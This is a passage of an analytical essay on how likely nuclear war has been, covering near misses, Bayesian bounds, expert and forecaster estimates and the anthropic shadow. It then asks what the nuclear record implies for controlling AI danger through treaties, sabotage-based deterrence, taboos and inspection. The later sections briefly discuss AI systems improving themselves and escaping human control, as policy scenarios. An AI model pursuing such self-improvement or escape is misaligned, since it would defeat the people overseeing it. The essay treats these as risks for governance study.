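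The method shows which evidence matters most, though it does not produce a number worth quoting. A document proving that Savitsky never gave the order would remove nearly all of the danger estimated in the table. If he did give it, the largest uncertainty is what Kennedy and Khrushchev would have done next. Most of the dispute about B-59 concerns what happened on board, but no Soviet sailor could have known how the two leaders would react.

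### Hidden cases and inflated ones

Historians can apply these tests only to incidents they know about. The report the Soviet submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59. If the men aboard had all kept quiet, the incident would be missing from every list of near misses.

Even thorough research leaves gaps in the evidence. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used archives in four countries and interviewed many former officials for their work on Cold War crises, but they found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev made the problem worse by telling various officials what they wanted to hear. In the dispute over whether Soviet leaders feared an attack during the Able Archer exercise of 1983, each side can interpret the missing Politburo records in its own favour.

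The historian Niall Ferguson has proposed that scholars consider only those alternatives that people at the time wrote down. Levy thinks this is too restrictive, because people do not record everything and some records are lost. Lebow adds that the rule would exclude impulses, accidents and oversights, which make up much of what happens in a near miss.

Governments have the most reason to hide their most embarrassing incidents, so some of the worst near misses may be absent from public lists. Most public cases are American or Soviet. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have released much less, so the small number of known near misses there suggests secrecy more than it suggests a safer record.

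The incidents that become public may look more dangerous than they were, especially when the main source is someone who claims to have prevented disaster. Lebow and Richard Herrmann interviewed American, Soviet and European officials who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all thought it had to end when and how it did, but Lebow reports that they also insisted arms control or German unification could easily have failed without their own skill. A retired officer describing a near miss has the same reason to exaggerate the danger and the importance of his own decision. Campaigners for disarmament have reason to repeat the most frightening version, while governments often prefer a reassuring one, as Russia did when it played down Petrov's role.

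A convenient counterfactual can also do harm. Former Kennedy officials argued that Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been tougher beforehand. Lebow says there was no evidence for this, and that the belief helped lead to the American intervention in Vietnam. Soviet evidence from the Gorbachev years suggested the opposite, that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve.

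Secrecy hides some cases and exaggeration distorts others, so the two do not cancel each other out. Historians can do more about exaggeration, by giving more weight to records made soon after an event, before anyone could build a reputation on it, and to witnesses whose accounts make their own side look worse. By that standard, the near miss at Goldsboro, which Sandia's own engineers reported on within the year, is much better documented than the one on B-59.

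## What probability of nuclear war fits the record?

A single incident such as the one on B-59 gives very little idea of how likely a general war was. Another approach is to ask what level of risk could plausibly have produced the whole record of eighty-one years without a nuclear war.

### What eighty-one years can rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *p*)⁸¹. The second column of this table gives that chance for four values of *p*.

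| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Belief before seeing the record | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92.2% | 25% | 59% |
| 1% | 44.3% | 25% | 28% |
| 2% | 19.5% | 25% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 25% | 1% |

A steady risk of 5 per cent a year is hard to believe, because it would have given the world only about one chance in sixty of avoiding nuclear war this long. The rule that puts the highest plausible risk of a warhead accident at about 3/*n* after *n* safe trials also applies to years. After 81 years without nuclear war, the highest plausible constant risk is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

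The record sets no lower limit on the risk. A risk of one in 10,000 a year would make the record 99 per cent likely, and a risk of one in a million would fit slightly better. Neither a single nuclear explosion in war nor the nuclear destruction of several countries has happened since 1945, so the record sets the same upper limit for both, although the first must be at least as likely as the second.

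The last two columns use Bayes's theorem to combine the record with the earlier beliefs of a hypothetical analyst, who thinks these four risks are the only possibilities and gives each a 25 per cent chance. She multiplies each belief by the chance of the record under that risk and gets 23.1, 11.1, 4.9 and 0.4 per cent. She then divides each result by their total, about 39 per cent, so that her new beliefs add up to 100 per cent. Her average estimate of the yearly risk falls from 2.0 to 0.6 per cent.

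A second analyst assigns probabilities of 10, 30, 40 and 20 per cent to the same four risks. His average starts at 2.1 per cent, nearly the same as the first analyst's, but falls only to 1.0 per cent. Both analysts now consider the 5 per cent risk very unlikely, but they still disagree about whether the lowest risk is the most likely.

### When the danger comes in bursts

Neither analyst should take these results too literally, because the danger has varied a great deal from year to year, and the length of the peace is evidence only about the total risk over the period. A steady 1 per cent risk of war each year gives a 44 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 81 years. A 56 per cent risk in October 1962, with no danger at any other time, gives the same chance. Both histories fit the record equally well, but in the second the world has been safe for over sixty years.

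The truth is probably somewhere in between. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than 10 per cent of the risk of nuclear war between 1955 and 2021, though it was only 0.13 per cent of that period.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent in a quiet year and 30 per cent in a crisis as bad as the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of nuclear war over the next 81 years would then be about 8 per cent with no such crisis, 35 per cent with one and 68 per cent with three. The chance depends mostly on how many severe crises occur and how dangerous each one is, and there have been very few to judge from.

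The risk in any year also depends on what happened in earlier years. The Cuban missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline, which probably made later crises a little safer. Crises between India and Pakistan seem to have made later ones more dangerous, since India has escalated further in each recent one.

Hellman knows that the risk varies but uses a constant rate for the future, on the grounds that nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. A constant rate is reasonable for estimating a long-run average. It is less helpful to a government in a crisis, when the average is far too low, or to anyone trying to work out whether the danger has changed since the Cold War.

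### The coin on its edge

Hellman's main idea is that the record contains more information than a count of years without war. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and so far every toss has come up tails. The coin is probably weighted heavily towards tails if it dropped flat each time, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads is more likely than the results alone would indicate.

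Hellman's model is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accident until July 2000. That month, a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had already been bursting at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those bursts had punctured a tank. Engineers could have estimated the likelihood of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks a study of these steps might well have grounded the Concorde before anyone died.

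He would treat nuclear war the same way. Historians can count how often events reached the early steps. For the later steps, which nobody has observed, he suggests looking at how often ordinary deterrence has failed and at war games that ended in nuclear war. The American general John Hyten described one such game in 2018.

The comparison is useful, but Hellman chose the Concorde knowing that it had crashed. Other machines have minor faults for decades and never have the disaster those faults seem to foreshadow. The example shows that partial failures can be a warning, but not how often they are one.

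### What a list of near misses can prove

The number of near misses alone doesn't show that nuclear war was likely or that the barriers against it are strong. People draw both conclusions from the same list, because some see each near miss as a sign of danger and others see each recovery as a sign that the barriers work.

Suppose historians find 30 near misses in 81 years, none of which led to war. By the rule of three, the chance that a near miss leads to war is below about 3/30, or 10 per cent. Near misses happened 30/81 times a year, so the limit on the yearly risk is

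30/81 × 3/30 = 3/81

or 3.7 per cent, exactly as before. If historians find 300 near misses instead, each one looks ten times safer but they happen ten times as often, and the answer is still 3.7 per cent. The number of near misses cancels out.

A near miss adds information only when there is separate evidence of how close it came to war, such as how many safeguards were left when it stopped. Andrew Bennett hopes for a longer list of close calls, but researchers would therefore need to rate the severity of each one before the list could set a minimum for the danger.

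The best evidence for strong barriers is the 151 false warnings that Senators Hart and Goldwater counted over eighteen months. None led to a launch, so the chance that an ordinary alarm of this kind leads to war is probably below 2 per cent and may be thousands of times lower. Only four of the warnings reached the second stage of the warning procedure and none reached the president, a steep drop that we should expect if the barriers are strong.

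But the early barriers were tested 151 times, the second stage four times and the last not at all, and every test came in a fairly quiet period. Hellman's coin better describes a crisis like that of October 1962, when several separate chains of events progressed far toward nuclear war within a few days.

### The odds in October 1962

Participants in the Cuban missile crisis gave very different odds. Kennedy later said the chance of war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another member of the ExComm, recalled that he and others had seen no real risk of one. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes all three and himself puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent.

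Kennedy and Bundy may have disagreed partly because they were estimating different things. Kennedy was talking about war, which could have stayed conventional. If his figure was 40 per cent and only one such war in forty would have turned nuclear, he and Bundy would have agreed. But one in forty seems far too low for a war that probably would have begun with an attack on Soviet troops who had nuclear weapons. Bundy's figure also looks too low if it reflects what American officials knew in 1962, because they didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes.

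The peaceful ending is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's. Its probability was 99 per cent on Bundy's figure and about 58 per cent on the middle of Kennedy's range, a ratio of less than two to one.

Hellman believes that the submarine incidents are enough to justify his 10 per cent estimate. He suggests that, if the reports are correct, there was about a 25 per cent chance that B-59 would have fired its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. For the chance of full-scale war to reach 10 per cent, firing the torpedo would have needed at least a 40 per cent chance of causing one. That is possible, but nobody has good evidence that the chance was 40 per cent rather than 4 per cent.

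The method behind the 25 per cent is also weak. Hellman uses it again for a standoff at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American superior's order that he feared would lead to combat with Russian troops. Since one of the two officers thought the risk worth taking, Hellman gives a rough initial chance of 50 per cent that the British general would have agreed. But these officers became famous because they disagreed, so they are not a random sample. The same method would give 50 per cent for every order that one person gives and another refuses, however unusual the order or the refusal.

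His estimate for 1962 is still a reasonable judgement, because the submarines were only one of several dangers that month. The figure depends on how he weighs the whole crisis, and another careful reader of the same history could choose 3 per cent or 30.

### Estimates for an ordinary year

Hellman estimates that between the end of the Cold War and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the risk of nuclear war was about 1 per cent a year, meaning somewhere between a third of 1 per cent and 3 per cent. He reaches this figure by ruling out those ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10 per cent a year, the world should have had about six nuclear wars in sixty years, and the chance of none would be one in 400. At 0.1 per cent, deterrence should last about a thousand years. If a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis happens about every sixty years, ten to twenty would occur in that time,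 and Hellman doubts that humanity would survive so many.

The first half of this argument is sound, but the second half supports 1 per cent less well than Hellman suggests. One such crisis every sixty years, with a 10 per cent chance of war in each, comes to 0.17 per cent a year, which is nearer to the figure he rejects than to 1 per cent. Kennedy's odds would give between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent, and Bundy's about 0.02 per cent. To reach 1 per cent, Hellman needs a much higher risk in each crisis or a great deal of danger from smaller events. He lists many smaller events but says none was as dangerous as the Cuban crisis.

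William Perry, the former defence secretary, told Hellman in 2021 that he agreed with the estimate of 1 per cent a year. Hellman's figure in 2008 had been lower, between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year, according to *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, an online compilation of such estimates. In October 2022 Hellman compared the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once a year, which implies a yearly risk of about 17 per cent. At that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war for four years would be 48 per cent, so the fact that none has occurred since does not prove him wrong.

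Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, reached a similar result using a different method. He considered three ways a nuclear war could begin: directly from an international crisis, through an accident or a mistaken belief that an attack was under way, and out of a large conventional war. Using Bayes's theorem and other statistical reasoning, he found that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous sixty-six years was greater than 50 per cent, or just over 1 per cent a year if spread evenly.

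The agreement between Hellman and Lundgren is less impressive than it looks, because a very simple rule also gives about 1 per cent a year. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that someone who starts by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then sees *n* years without the event, should put the chance for the next year at 1/(*n* + 2). After 81 years this is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. The rule gives the same answer for anything that has not happened in 81 years, however far-fetched. A figure near 1 per cent therefore deserves more confidence than the rule only if facts about nuclear weapons support it.

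The risk analysts Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to build an estimate from such facts in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They modelled only the danger that Russia or the United States might mistake a false alarm for an attack. They treated alarms as arriving at random and used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine before an alarm led to a launch.

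A rough calculation with invented figures shows how sensitive this method is to its assumptions. Four serious alarms in eighteen months is about 2.7 a year. If one in a hundred such alarms reached the president, and the president ordered a launch one time in twenty, the risk would be about 0.13 per cent a year. If both guesses were ten times too low, the risk would be 13 per cent a year, and if both were ten times too high, it would be 0.0013 per cent.

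Barrett and colleagues also found little public data, even on how often American officers held the conferences that follow a possible warning, let alone their Soviet or Russian counterparts. *Time to nuclear Armageddon* gives their range as 0.0001 to 7 per cent a year and notes that the top of the range cannot have been the risk in every year, because at a constant 7 per cent the chance of a nuclear war within seventy years would have been 99 per cent. The 7 per cent figure could still be right for one especially bad year.

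| Estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | War during the Cuban missile crisis | 33–50% |
| Bundy | Nuclear exchange during the same crisis | 1% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war from such a crisis | Over 10% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war in a normal year after the Cold War | About 1% (0.3–3%) |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war at some point in 66 years | Over 50% |
| Barrett and colleagues | War from a false alarm, in one year | 0.0001–7% |

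### Can forecasters do better?

*Allegedly Unique Events*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, presents Philip Tetlock's answer to the objection that nobody can give a probability for an event that has never happened. He suggests collecting hundreds of events that clever people call unique and testing whether anyone can forecast them. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence agency held forecasting tournaments on questions such as who would be the next president of Russia. Some volunteers did consistently well, and events that the best of them gave a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time.

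This is a good answer to anyone who rejects such probabilities altogether, but it is less reassuring about very small ones. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each 0.1 per cent. There is a 5 per cent chance that none will happen if the first is right, and a 26 per cent chance that at least one will if the second is right. Even 300 questions might not show who was better, and nuclear forecasters have far fewer comparable cases with known results.

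In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear explosion over London during the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) mentions that exercise and reports a more systematic test. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held three workshops in 2024 with thirty-six participants, including skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on particular countries. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, and every crisis began with twenty-five deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: a hundred more deaths, an enemy nuclear alert, enemy use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American use of one, and an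 enemy nuclear attack on an American state.

In one of the crises with China, participants' estimates of the probability of the final stage, all-out nuclear war, varied by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, all-out nuclear war would be expected after about eleven seconds according to one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe according to another's.

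Multiplication explains part of this gap. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000 for the whole chain. Someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets one in 10 billion. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10 for each step, but by a factor of 100,000 for the whole chain.

Participants also disagreed about how all-out war would come about. On average, each participant put 70 to 75 per cent of the chance of all-out war on a single route, which suggests they were individually confident about how it would unfold. But for every crisis, the group named at least five different routes as the most likely. Experts in one field were no more pessimistic than those in another.

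Kwong and colleagues blame the disagreement mainly on how little anyone understands escalation, and partly on their method. They are probably right, though some participants struggled with conditional probability, which may have produced some of the strangest figures. The researchers could not test whose estimates were accurate because none of the crises happened. They advise forecasters to round to one significant figure or the nearest power of ten, and to publish the range of opinion with the average.

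Governments already act on such numbers. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded his troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before they could be surrounded, so nobody knows whether the estimate was good, but it seems to have prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using nuclear weapons.

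The record and the estimates provide fairly strong evidence that the average yearly risk of nuclear war since 1945 was probably below 3 per cent, but only weak evidence of how far below. Figures between 0.1 and 1 per cent all have respectable arguments behind them, and nobody has shown which is right. Over a life of eighty-five years, a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent means a 57 per cent chance of nuclear war, while a risk of 0.1 per cent means a chance of about 8 per cent.

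### The anthropic shadow

All these calculations treat eighty-one years of survival as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that it is, because only survivors can examine the record, and a war that killed everyone would have left none. The resulting bias is called an observer selection effect.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this bias makes people underestimate the most destructive dangers. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, with *P* at 50 per cent and *Q* at 10 per cent. Catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with anyone to study history, and on only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, do the historians find a catastrophe. If they took 9 per cent as the true risk, they would be too low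 by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They list global nuclear war among the threats to human existence, but most of their article is about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

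Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Survivors would find the 9 per cent frequency if the true risk were 50 per cent, but they don't know the true risk and have to infer it from what they find. A history of eleven periods with one catastrophe, which they survived, is about 72 times as likely if the risk in each period is 9 per cent as it is if the risk is 50 per cent. At the higher risk, a planet would hardly ever have ten quiet periods out of eleven. Long survival is therefore evidence of a low risk, and Thomas shows that this cancels the bias, so the observed frequency remains a fair guide.

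The same reasoning works for wars that would kill everyone. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 5 per cent yearly risk of such a war, and another 1,000 each have a 0.1 per cent risk. After 81 years, about 16 planets in the first group and 922 in the second would still have people. Someone who lives on a surviving planet and doesn't know its group should be about 98 per cent confident that it is in the safer group.

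A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that there is only one Earth, and that anyone who examines its history will find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was. In the same way, a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so its catch can't be used to estimate how many small fish are in the pond. On this view, people should take their own existence as given and infer nothing from it.

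Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so its survival clearly gives her evidence that the risk is low. A person on Earth can know everything she knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that he is the human and she is the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

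*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. If history ran many times, observers under a blue sky would on average have a misleading record. But once they know the record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

These objections are persuasive. Thomas admits that one of his premises is controversial, since it concerns how people should reason before they know who or where they are, and philosophers have argued about these questions for decades. But the alternative is hard to accept, because it implies that someone who had survived a million years of supposedly deadly danger would have learned nothing about how deadly it was.

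### Wars that most people would survive

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for asteroids, because most possible nuclear wars would have left many people alive. A nuclear torpedo fired in 1962 or an explosion at Goldsboro would have killed a small fraction of humanity, and historians would have recorded it. The absence of such events is therefore ordinary evidence, even if Ćirković and colleagues are right about extinction.

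Their formula can show roughly how big the correction could be for larger wars if *Q* is taken as the share of people who would survive. This makes the correction larger, because their own *Q* is the chance that humanity survives at all, which is much higher. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan kills up to a billion people, mostly because smoke and dust reduce the sunlight that crops need. That is about one person in eight, so an apparent risk of 1 per cent would become 1.14 per cent. A war that killed half of humanity would roughly double the estimate, to 2 per cent.

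The correction is large only for a war that would have killed nearly everyone. If nine people in ten died, an apparent risk of 1 per cent would have to be raised to almost 10 per cent. Even that correction is much smaller than the disagreement at the Carnegie workshops.

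## How much confidence does a designed exit from AI danger deserve?

People who disagree about why the world survived the nuclear age also disagree about what to expect from artificial intelligence. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wants the United States and China to sign an AI treaty modelled on nuclear arms control. "The world has done this before," he said in a 20 September interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

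Khanna fears that people will misuse AI or lose control of it. His treaty would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people to train them. Many researchers think this could lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A treaty that worked would be a designed exit, a deliberate plan to reduce an acute technological danger to a low level and keep it there.

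The nuclear record is not enough evidence to conclude, as some people do, that humanity managed the bomb and can therefore manage AI, or, as others do, that humanity was lucky and so nobody should trust a plan.

### Who draws which lesson

The hopeful lesson is more common. The Rim Country Gazette column calls the nuclear record one of the great success stories in human history and credits it to statecraft. "Our survival was not an accident," it says. It also wrongly claims that American presidents never considered a nuclear first strike during the Cold War. Eisenhower's advisers endorsed plans for atomic attacks on China in 1953. The Financial Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) likewise proposes that the United States and China negotiate an AI disarmament treaty.

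John Mueller, who thinks the bomb hardly mattered to the long peace, reaches a hopeful conclusion for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists failed predictions of doom, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Mueller thinks warnings about AI belong on the same list. But he also agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If the nuclear danger was mostly imaginary, surviving it is little evidence that society can restrain a real one.

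Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth puts more weight on chance. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, he borrows Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would start the fire on purpose, but either might start it by provocation or mistake. Kluth writes that with AI, the matches make sparks by themselves and build new matches. Schelling's theory assumes that everyone in the room fears the fire, but an AI system may not fear it.

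Kluth still wants the rivals to slow down and verify each other's work. Even Orlando Sentinel's *Out Of Control* (2026), which argues that scientists and leaders have had little influence over the growth of destructive weapons, calls for independent evaluators. Hardly anyone who stresses luck concludes that planning is useless. That conclusion would be wrong, because surviving by luck is a reason to improve safeguards rather than abandon them.

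### A danger survived but not ended

The nuclear age is at best a partial example of an exit, because governments have lived with the danger for eighty-one years without ending it.

The difference matters more the longer the danger lasts. Suppose a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If the risk never falls, the chance of getting through two centuries is about 13 per cent. If the risk halves every ten years, the chance is about 82 per cent, and further centuries hardly reduce it. An exit requires the risk to keep falling in this way, and nobody can show that the risk of nuclear war has done so.

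Governments have made smaller exits from nuclear danger. South Africa took apart its six bombs and has not rebuilt them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty got rid of a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, though it collapsed after three decades. These cases show that a government can give up a weapon it already has, but not that rivals can do so permanently while they still distrust each other.

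### How much survival proves

Suppose someone is undecided about whether the measures against nuclear war were reliable, and gives each answer a 50 per cent chance. She thinks the world had a 95 per cent chance of surviving if the measures were reliable and a 50 per cent chance if they weren't. After learning that the world survived, her belief in reliable design should be

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.66

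or 66 per cent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war have moved her by only 16 percentage points, because survival was quite likely either way.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous she thinks the period would have been without reliable design:

| Chance of survival without reliable design | Belief in reliable design after survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 51% |

The less dangerous the nuclear age was, the less evidence its peaceful outcome provides that people can control a dangerous technology, which is a problem for Mueller's kind of optimism. An optimist can take much encouragement from survival only by believing that the world would probably have been destroyed without good design.

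Sandia's engineers found that a single crash at Goldsboro had defeated several safeguards, and known improvements to American bombs were then delayed for years. If such failures and delays are twice as likely when design is unreliable, they lower the 66 per cent probability that design is reliable to 49 per cent, slightly below where it started.

These figures are still about nuclear weapons. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that success with the bomb is a fair guide to success with AI, and that otherwise it is no guide at all. The 66 per cent then becomes about 56 per cent for AI, even before counting the evidence from Goldsboro. All of these numbers are invented, but no reasonable choice of numbers makes the nuclear record strong evidence that a plan for AI would work.

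Good luck in the nuclear age, such as the wind that saved the bomber at Grand Forks, does not make a fortunate accident any more likely the next time an AI system fails.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence works best when both sides can retaliate and both would know of an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI counterpart called mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War term for a standoff in which each side could destroy the other. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try.

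In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by stressing that AI deterrence works differently from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while their version stops an AI project before it succeeds. They argue that it therefore needs neither a second-strike capability nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison that looks less reassuring since the United States and Iran went to war in 2026.

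Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state may lose little more through sabotage than by obeying. It loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or carries on until its rivals wreck it. If sabotage works four times in five, a state that carries on still has a one-in-five chance of success. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, risks losing cities it would have kept by holding back.

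Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can start with mild sabotage and escalate, and that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection. This would slow the project. But if the state accepts the cost, its rivals have to make a more serious threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once AI projects can resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and calls that situation dangerously unstable. The United States and China would then each be threatening missile strikes on a nuclear-armed rival to prevent an AI disaster.

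*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare the nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level mental abilities. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of the attempt, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if

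*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *π* is 50 per cent, winning must be worth more than 102. If the enemy hides its weapons better and *π* falls to 10 per cent, winning must be worth more than 910. Greater damage also raises the threshold, so the damage a nuclear war would do helps to prevent one.

In the model's AI race, the damage a disaster would cause does not affect a state's decision to join. A state that waits gains no safety, because its rival will build the dangerous system anyway and a disaster would strike both. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether or not the state joins, it has no more reason to stay out when the disaster would be ten times worse.

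That conclusion assumes that one state's restraint does not reduce the danger. If joining the race makes both sides hurry and raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 25 per cent, the extra 5 percentage points are a reason to wait, and that reason is stronger the worse the disaster would be. The model is therefore best read as a warning about what happens when each side thinks its own caution is useless. Khanna disputes that belief, arguing that China does not want to lose control of AI either.

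Deterrence by sabotage also requires states to recognise the dangerous project in time. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to advanced AI, raises a similar difficulty in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which is that stopping dangerous work by force is useful only if outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it before it is too late.

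Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the red line, and argue that a vague line can still deter. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has taken down with a cyberattack even though the US government has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But the absence of such an attack doesn't prove that deterrence worked, just as the absence of nuclear war doesn't. Rivals may have held back for other reasons, or may not have had a reason to attack yet.

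Their argument about visibility is stronger. The largest data centres give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground, so rivals can find them. It is harder to see what happens inside, whereas early in the nuclear age governments could at least tell whether a bomb had gone off.

Other strategists want to make falling behind in AI safer, which would reduce the pressure to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026), proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry and its defences so that it could withstand whatever a rival's AI made possible. (Karl Mueller, of the research organisation RAND, is not John Mueller.)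 Missile submarines served a similar purpose in the Cold War because they could survive a first strike. The approach might prevent a war over AI, but it would not slow AI development, and it offers little protection if a system escapes everyone's control.

An AI race could also bring back the danger of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A plan for AI that made a nuclear war between China and the United States more likely would be a poor way out of AI danger.

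### Could a taboo form in time?

The nuclear taboo took more than a decade to form, even though it followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and applied to nuclear weapons of every size.

A taboo on AI as a whole is hardly possible, because millions of people use it every day for harmless work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A taboo would have to cover something more specific, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves or building a superintelligence.

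Some politicians are trying to draw that line in law. Senator Bernie Sanders helped introduce a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Khanna's own bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. But a taboo requires people to find the act itself repellent, and the public has never seen a superintelligence do harm. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which a ban on building superintelligence would do little to prevent.

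Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building a superintelligence as a grave provocation, though they expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes. That may happen, but the nuclear precedent suggests it would be slow without a shock terrible enough to change minds yet limited enough that people could still act. Nobody can plan for a disaster of exactly that size, so an exit that depends on a taboo against building superintelligence depends partly on luck.

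### What would an inspector count?

Nuclear inspectors work with physical things, so they can weigh plutonium, seal a container and watch a missile being cut up. Congressman Ro Khanna's proposed US-China AI treaty would have inspectors check data centres to see whether a company was training a model or running a finished one. He wants an agreement that is "both enforceable and verifiable", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

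A data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but its computations are as hard to see as the warheads inside a missile. If inspectors visited one data centre 18 times a year, the most New START allowed each side, they would come about every twenty days. They would miss about half of all forbidden projects that lasted ten days, but a six-month project would overlap with about nine visits.

How well inspection works depends on how fast AI could improve itself. David Abecassis, a critic of deterrence by sabotage, thinks an AI system might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, occasional visits would be almost useless, and inspectors would need continuous monitoring equipment.

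The parties would also have to agree on what the treaty forbids. Khanna told NBC that companies cannot yet build AI that trains itself, so governments can ban it before it exists. Kluth writes that the industry has already entered recursive self-improvement. They may mean different things, since AI can do much of the work on its successor while people still direct it. A treaty would need to specify how much human involvement is enough, and a company could keep just enough people in the process to comply.

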